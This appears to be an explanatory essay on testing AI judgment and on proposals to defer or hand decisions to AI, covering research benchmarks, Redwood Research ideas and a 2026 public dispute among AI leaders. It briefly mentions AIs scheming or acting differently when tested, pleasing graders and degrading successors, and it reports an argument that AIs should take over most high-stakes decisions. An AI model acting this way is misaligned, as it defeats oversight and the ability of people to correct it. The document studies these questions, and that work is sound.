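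The first AIs people defer to wouldn't need perfect judgment if they could improve it and pass the improvement on to their successors. If they start out good enough and have about a month's lead over the dangers they face, Redwood Research tentatively puts their chance of success above 90%. But an AI needs fairly good judgment to tell better judgment from worse. Without it, an AI could make each successor's judgment worse while rating it as better, because it would be checking its reasoning with the same reasoning, as Aisha would if she repeated her fuel calculation at high altitude.

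An essay from Redwood Research suggests aiming for AIs whose judgment matches that of the best human experts on AI safety. One objection is that these experts disagree strongly about what to do, so many of them must be wrong. The essay replies that errors within the range of reasonable expert opinion would mostly waste effort, perhaps slowing progress fivefold, because AIs could pursue many strategies at once and settle some disputes by experiment. It adds that human researchers would have the same problem if they did the work themselves. The first reply is convincing for research, where a bad idea usually wastes only time, but less convincing for a decision that people can make only once. The essay itself lists hasty, mistaken commitments among the errors that could be catastrophic.

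As with Total Trust, whether to defer depends on how the AI's decisions compare with the alternative. Redwood Research accepts that a developer who has run out of time might reasonably defer to AIs it has serious doubts about. Deference can also be partial. If AIs were fit to do everything except choose a strategy, people could keep choosing the strategy until later AIs were fit to do that too.

### Testing judgment without an answer key

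Redwood Research proposes testing AIs on problems that resemble the uncheckable ones but that somebody can assess. For example, physicists have worked on string theory for decades, so they could judge how an AI approached the field's early problems. Developers would have to keep the later results out of the AI's training data, perhaps by training it only on older text. Testers could also have an AI try to reproduce or improve unpublished research, such as work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which both study dangers from advanced AI.

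Forecasting is easier to score because events reveal the answers. Redwood Research imagines giving a huge amount of computing power to an AI that has not been trained to forecast, then asking it to forecast as well as it can. A sensible AI might train a copy of itself for the job and work out how far to trust the copy. If developers had already trained the AI on forecasting, a good score would be weaker evidence of good judgment on questions that cannot be checked, since the AI might have learned methods that work only for forecasting.

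Developers could also measure how far a model's good judgment extends beyond the work they supervised, much as they measure accuracy on a subject left out of training. They might train one version of the model with careful review of month-long projects and another with quick review of day-long ones, then give both the same harder projects that experts could still assess with great effort. If the two versions did about equally well, that would be some reason to expect good work on projects that no one can review. If the second did much worse, good results would depend on close review, which people can't provide on the hardest questions.

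The most direct test is to give the AI real work and see how it does. Redwood Research suggests that a trial could last a fifth as long as the period of deference it prepares for. If that period were five months and the AI worked 50 times as fast as a person, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work. But assessing a conceptually difficult project can take almost as long as doing it, so people might need years to find out how well the AI had done.

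Redwood Research doesn't expect these tests to provide high assurance. They can mislead if the AI is scheming, or if it behaves differently because it recognizes a test. When experts must grade the answers, an AI could score well by copying their mistakes. The plan also assumes that ordinary distribution shifts are unlikely to make the tests badly misleading, although moving from testing to full deference would be a massive shift. The altered riddles are a reason to doubt that assumption, since changing a few words made models' performance on the originals a poor guide to their performance on the new versions.

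### Whether models prefer the research that experts prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers considered each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, discussing their disagreements and revising their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each, a researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

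The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time. The estimate for human experts is 77%, based on scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. The other 18 models all scored close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing. If all 19 had guessed, the best would have scored about 60% or more roughly half the time, so Fable 5's result alone is weak evidence of skill. But its score rose by 12 points when it reasoned for longer, both in this test and in one where it scored proposals one at a time, which makes luck less likely. Baig and colleagues note that having so few pairs makes it hard to rank the models.

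Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

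The benchmark measures agreement with experts because there were no research results to show which proposal was better. Before discussion and filtering, the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Suppose the experts choose the better proposal in 75 of 100 pairs. A model that agrees with them on 60 pairs could have chosen the better proposal in as few as 35 pairs, or in as many as 85 if its 40 disagreements included all 25 of the experts' mistakes. The scores can't rule out that a model is a better judge than the experts, but this is unlikely for models that are swayed by the order of the proposals.

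A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimates that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and notes that Fable 5 did little written reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both the experts and Fable 5 might have judged better with more time and information.

Models also seem to be worse than people at coming up with promising projects. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI research proposals with papers that people published in 2026. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were written by AI, rated the AI proposals almost as highly for presentation but judged them much less likely to succeed. AI proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the models probably weren't finding opportunities that people had overlooked. The comparison favors people, because the papers came from projects that had gone well enough to publish. Still, someone who judged the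 proposals by their presentation would have overrated the AI proposals.

### Research with measurable results

Models do much better when experiments can show who was right. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* gave models and human experts eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data, with up to 40 hours of computing time for experiments on each. The model or expert decided what to try and how to interpret the results, while a separate AI wrote the code. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the models were compared with the best expert attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it needed roughly 17 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

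Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that could be scored quickly and reliably. On four of them, they also tested two older models, Claude Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5, without showing the models their scores or how the scoring worked. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, chance could explain either fall, and the experts might also have done worse without scores.

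Both models responded by making their own tests. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the hidden scores poorly. Good judgment without feedback may therefore partly mean finding a substitute for it, which is possible for a data problem but much harder for a question in ethics.

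Even with scores, the models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best experts measured how much scores varied by chance and disregarded improvements smaller than that, but Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the research literature in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in the experts' submissions.

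Two differences could explain the contrast with *TASTE*. Opus 5.5 had feedback, and it only had to solve problems that Jaffe and Sherburn supplied, whereas *TASTE* is partly about which problems are worth solving. The two benchmarks can't show whether models do worse because they lack feedback or because choosing a problem is harder for them than solving one.

### Whether the skill carries over

Skill on checkable tasks may help AIs answer questions that can't be checked. For example, finding a gap in a proof or in a policy argument requires noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow. Redwood Research observes that people learn largely from feedback on their behavior, yet many seem to make decent decisions in areas where they are often confused. It hopes that AIs could learn similarly transferable judgment from forecasting, or from games where the player is very unsure how things work. Companies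 also have some commercial reason to improve AI's work on hard-to-check tasks, because customers want those tasks done.

A model can succeed on checkable tasks by methods that don't work when answers can't be checked. Opus 5.5 could try an idea, look at the score and try something else, whereas a government deciding whether to permit a dangerous technology may get only one attempt. Training may also make a model good at pleasing whoever grades it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very unwise. In Mowshowitz's view, the model can solve extremely hard problems and produce what an AI grader will rate highly, but it struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, though Mowshowitz reports that most of the feedback on Astra has been negative.

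There is little direct evidence of a connection. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compares 11 models' scores on a standard programming benchmark with how well they choose between two options partway through a long task. The correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.89, so models that program better probably tend to choose better, but the tendency may be very weak. GPT-5.5 ranked eighth at programming and second at choosing, while DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth at programming and tenth at choosing.

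Developers may also have reasons to make an AI's judgment worse on particular subjects. Redwood Research points out that an honest AI with a good understanding of the situation might tell a company that it was being reckless, and the company might train the AI not to say so. The AI could then have an excellent record on everything people can check and still give bad advice about whether the company should slow down.

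One response is to give AI only the safety research that a test can score. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes automated researchers that each try to fix one fault in a model, and calls this work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark can measure whether a fix works. Anthropic cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgment lets errors through. This approach avoids relying on AI for uncheckable questions, but people still have to answer them.

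### Handing decisions to morally reflective AIs

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (June 2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change. The essay also argues that AIs should revise their values after careful reflection, because people's current values may be badly wrong.

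Population ethics, the study of how to compare possible populations, shows how much could depend on an answer that cannot be checked. Suppose a civilization can create either 1,000 people with 1 unit of well-being each or 10 people with 50 units each. If total well-being is what matters, the first option is better, by 1,000 to 500. On a critical-level theory, a new life adds value to the extent that its well-being exceeds some threshold and subtracts value to the extent that it falls short. If the threshold is 5, the first option is worth −4,000 and the second 450.

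Bentham's Bulldog argues that acting on the wrong moral theory could lose nearly all the value of the future, and that people are unlikely to find the right one, or to act on it if they do. If there are no moral facts, he argues, AIs should find a compromise among the theories people would accept after ideal reflection.

The essay sets conditions that current AIs don't meet. Before a handover, people should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, are good at philosophy, and have coherent values that they remain willing to change. The AIs should be intelligent enough for the decisions they would take on and should have done well at lower-stakes ones, such as running a company. People should also spend a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

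The conditions about moral judgment are the hardest to test. Success in business shows little about whether an AI understands population ethics. The essay suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but such a survey would measure expert approval, as *TASTE* does. The essay also predicts that good AIs will hold some moral views that people reject. An AI whose reflection had gone wrong would also hold such views. As with Ann and Beth, there might be too few undisputed questions left for people to judge which kind of AI they had.

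### Letting AI judge the values of other AIs

A more skeptical argument concerns the narrower task of assessing whether other AIs have good values. This requires deciding what counts as a bad value or a harmful action, and testing whether a given model shows it. AI can help with the testing, because people can compare its verdicts with a stated standard. But if an AI chooses the standard, people have nothing independent to check its choice against. To trust that choice, they would first have to know that the AI's own values were good, which is the kind of thing the assessment was meant to establish. On this argument, AI judgment deserves some weight in applying a standard but very little in choosing one.

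People often trust what they can't verify, which may be a reason to defer to AI on these questions. Scientists, for example, rely on experiments they have never repeated. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that they can do so because they can hold one another responsible, which they can't do with an AI. It might be enough for the AI to behave predictably and let people correct its mistakes, but on these questions people may not notice the mistakes. People could instead approve each change an AI proposes to a standard, but the result would then depend on their own judgment.

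### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about handing decisions over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills attributed a similar view to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The argument was that if AI had proved better than people at jobs such as curing diseases and preventing disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on staying in control. Mills also quoted earlier statements by Amodei that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but would want to stay in charge in many other cases even if they made worse decisions.

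Supporters of handing decisions to AI compare it to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because anyone can count a car's crashes per million miles, but there is no such count for decisions about how to govern a country or what to value.

Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that losing all agency and control in return for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch". Someone could make either objection and still believe that an AI would decide better than people.

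Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on November 25 that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. The full reply appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. In it, he distinguishes governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposes both government by AI and autocracy because he thinks people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for better decisions, though he doubts autocracy would lead to them.

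Amodei thinks that letting AI do more tasks could save many lives, but that society may want limits in some areas, such as AI building new AI systems with little human supervision. Amodei calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research, but urges caution because people may not be able to trust its work. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Axios stood by its story and suggested that the leaders' positions may be closer in practice than their rhetoric implies.

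Better evidence about AI judgment would not answer Amodei's objection about government, because Total Trust tests whose decisions you expect to turn out better, while the objection is about who has the right to decide. Bentham's Bulldog replies to this type of objection that, on several plausible views, the quality of decisions matters more than whether people had a say in them. People could also keep control of nearby resources and leave distant ones to AI.

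The two positions are easier to reconcile if AI only gives advice. Legislators could ask an AI what a law would do and then vote as they saw fit. But they would need to understand the subject well enough to question the answer. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Legislators would then still vote, but with little basis for rejecting the AI's advice.
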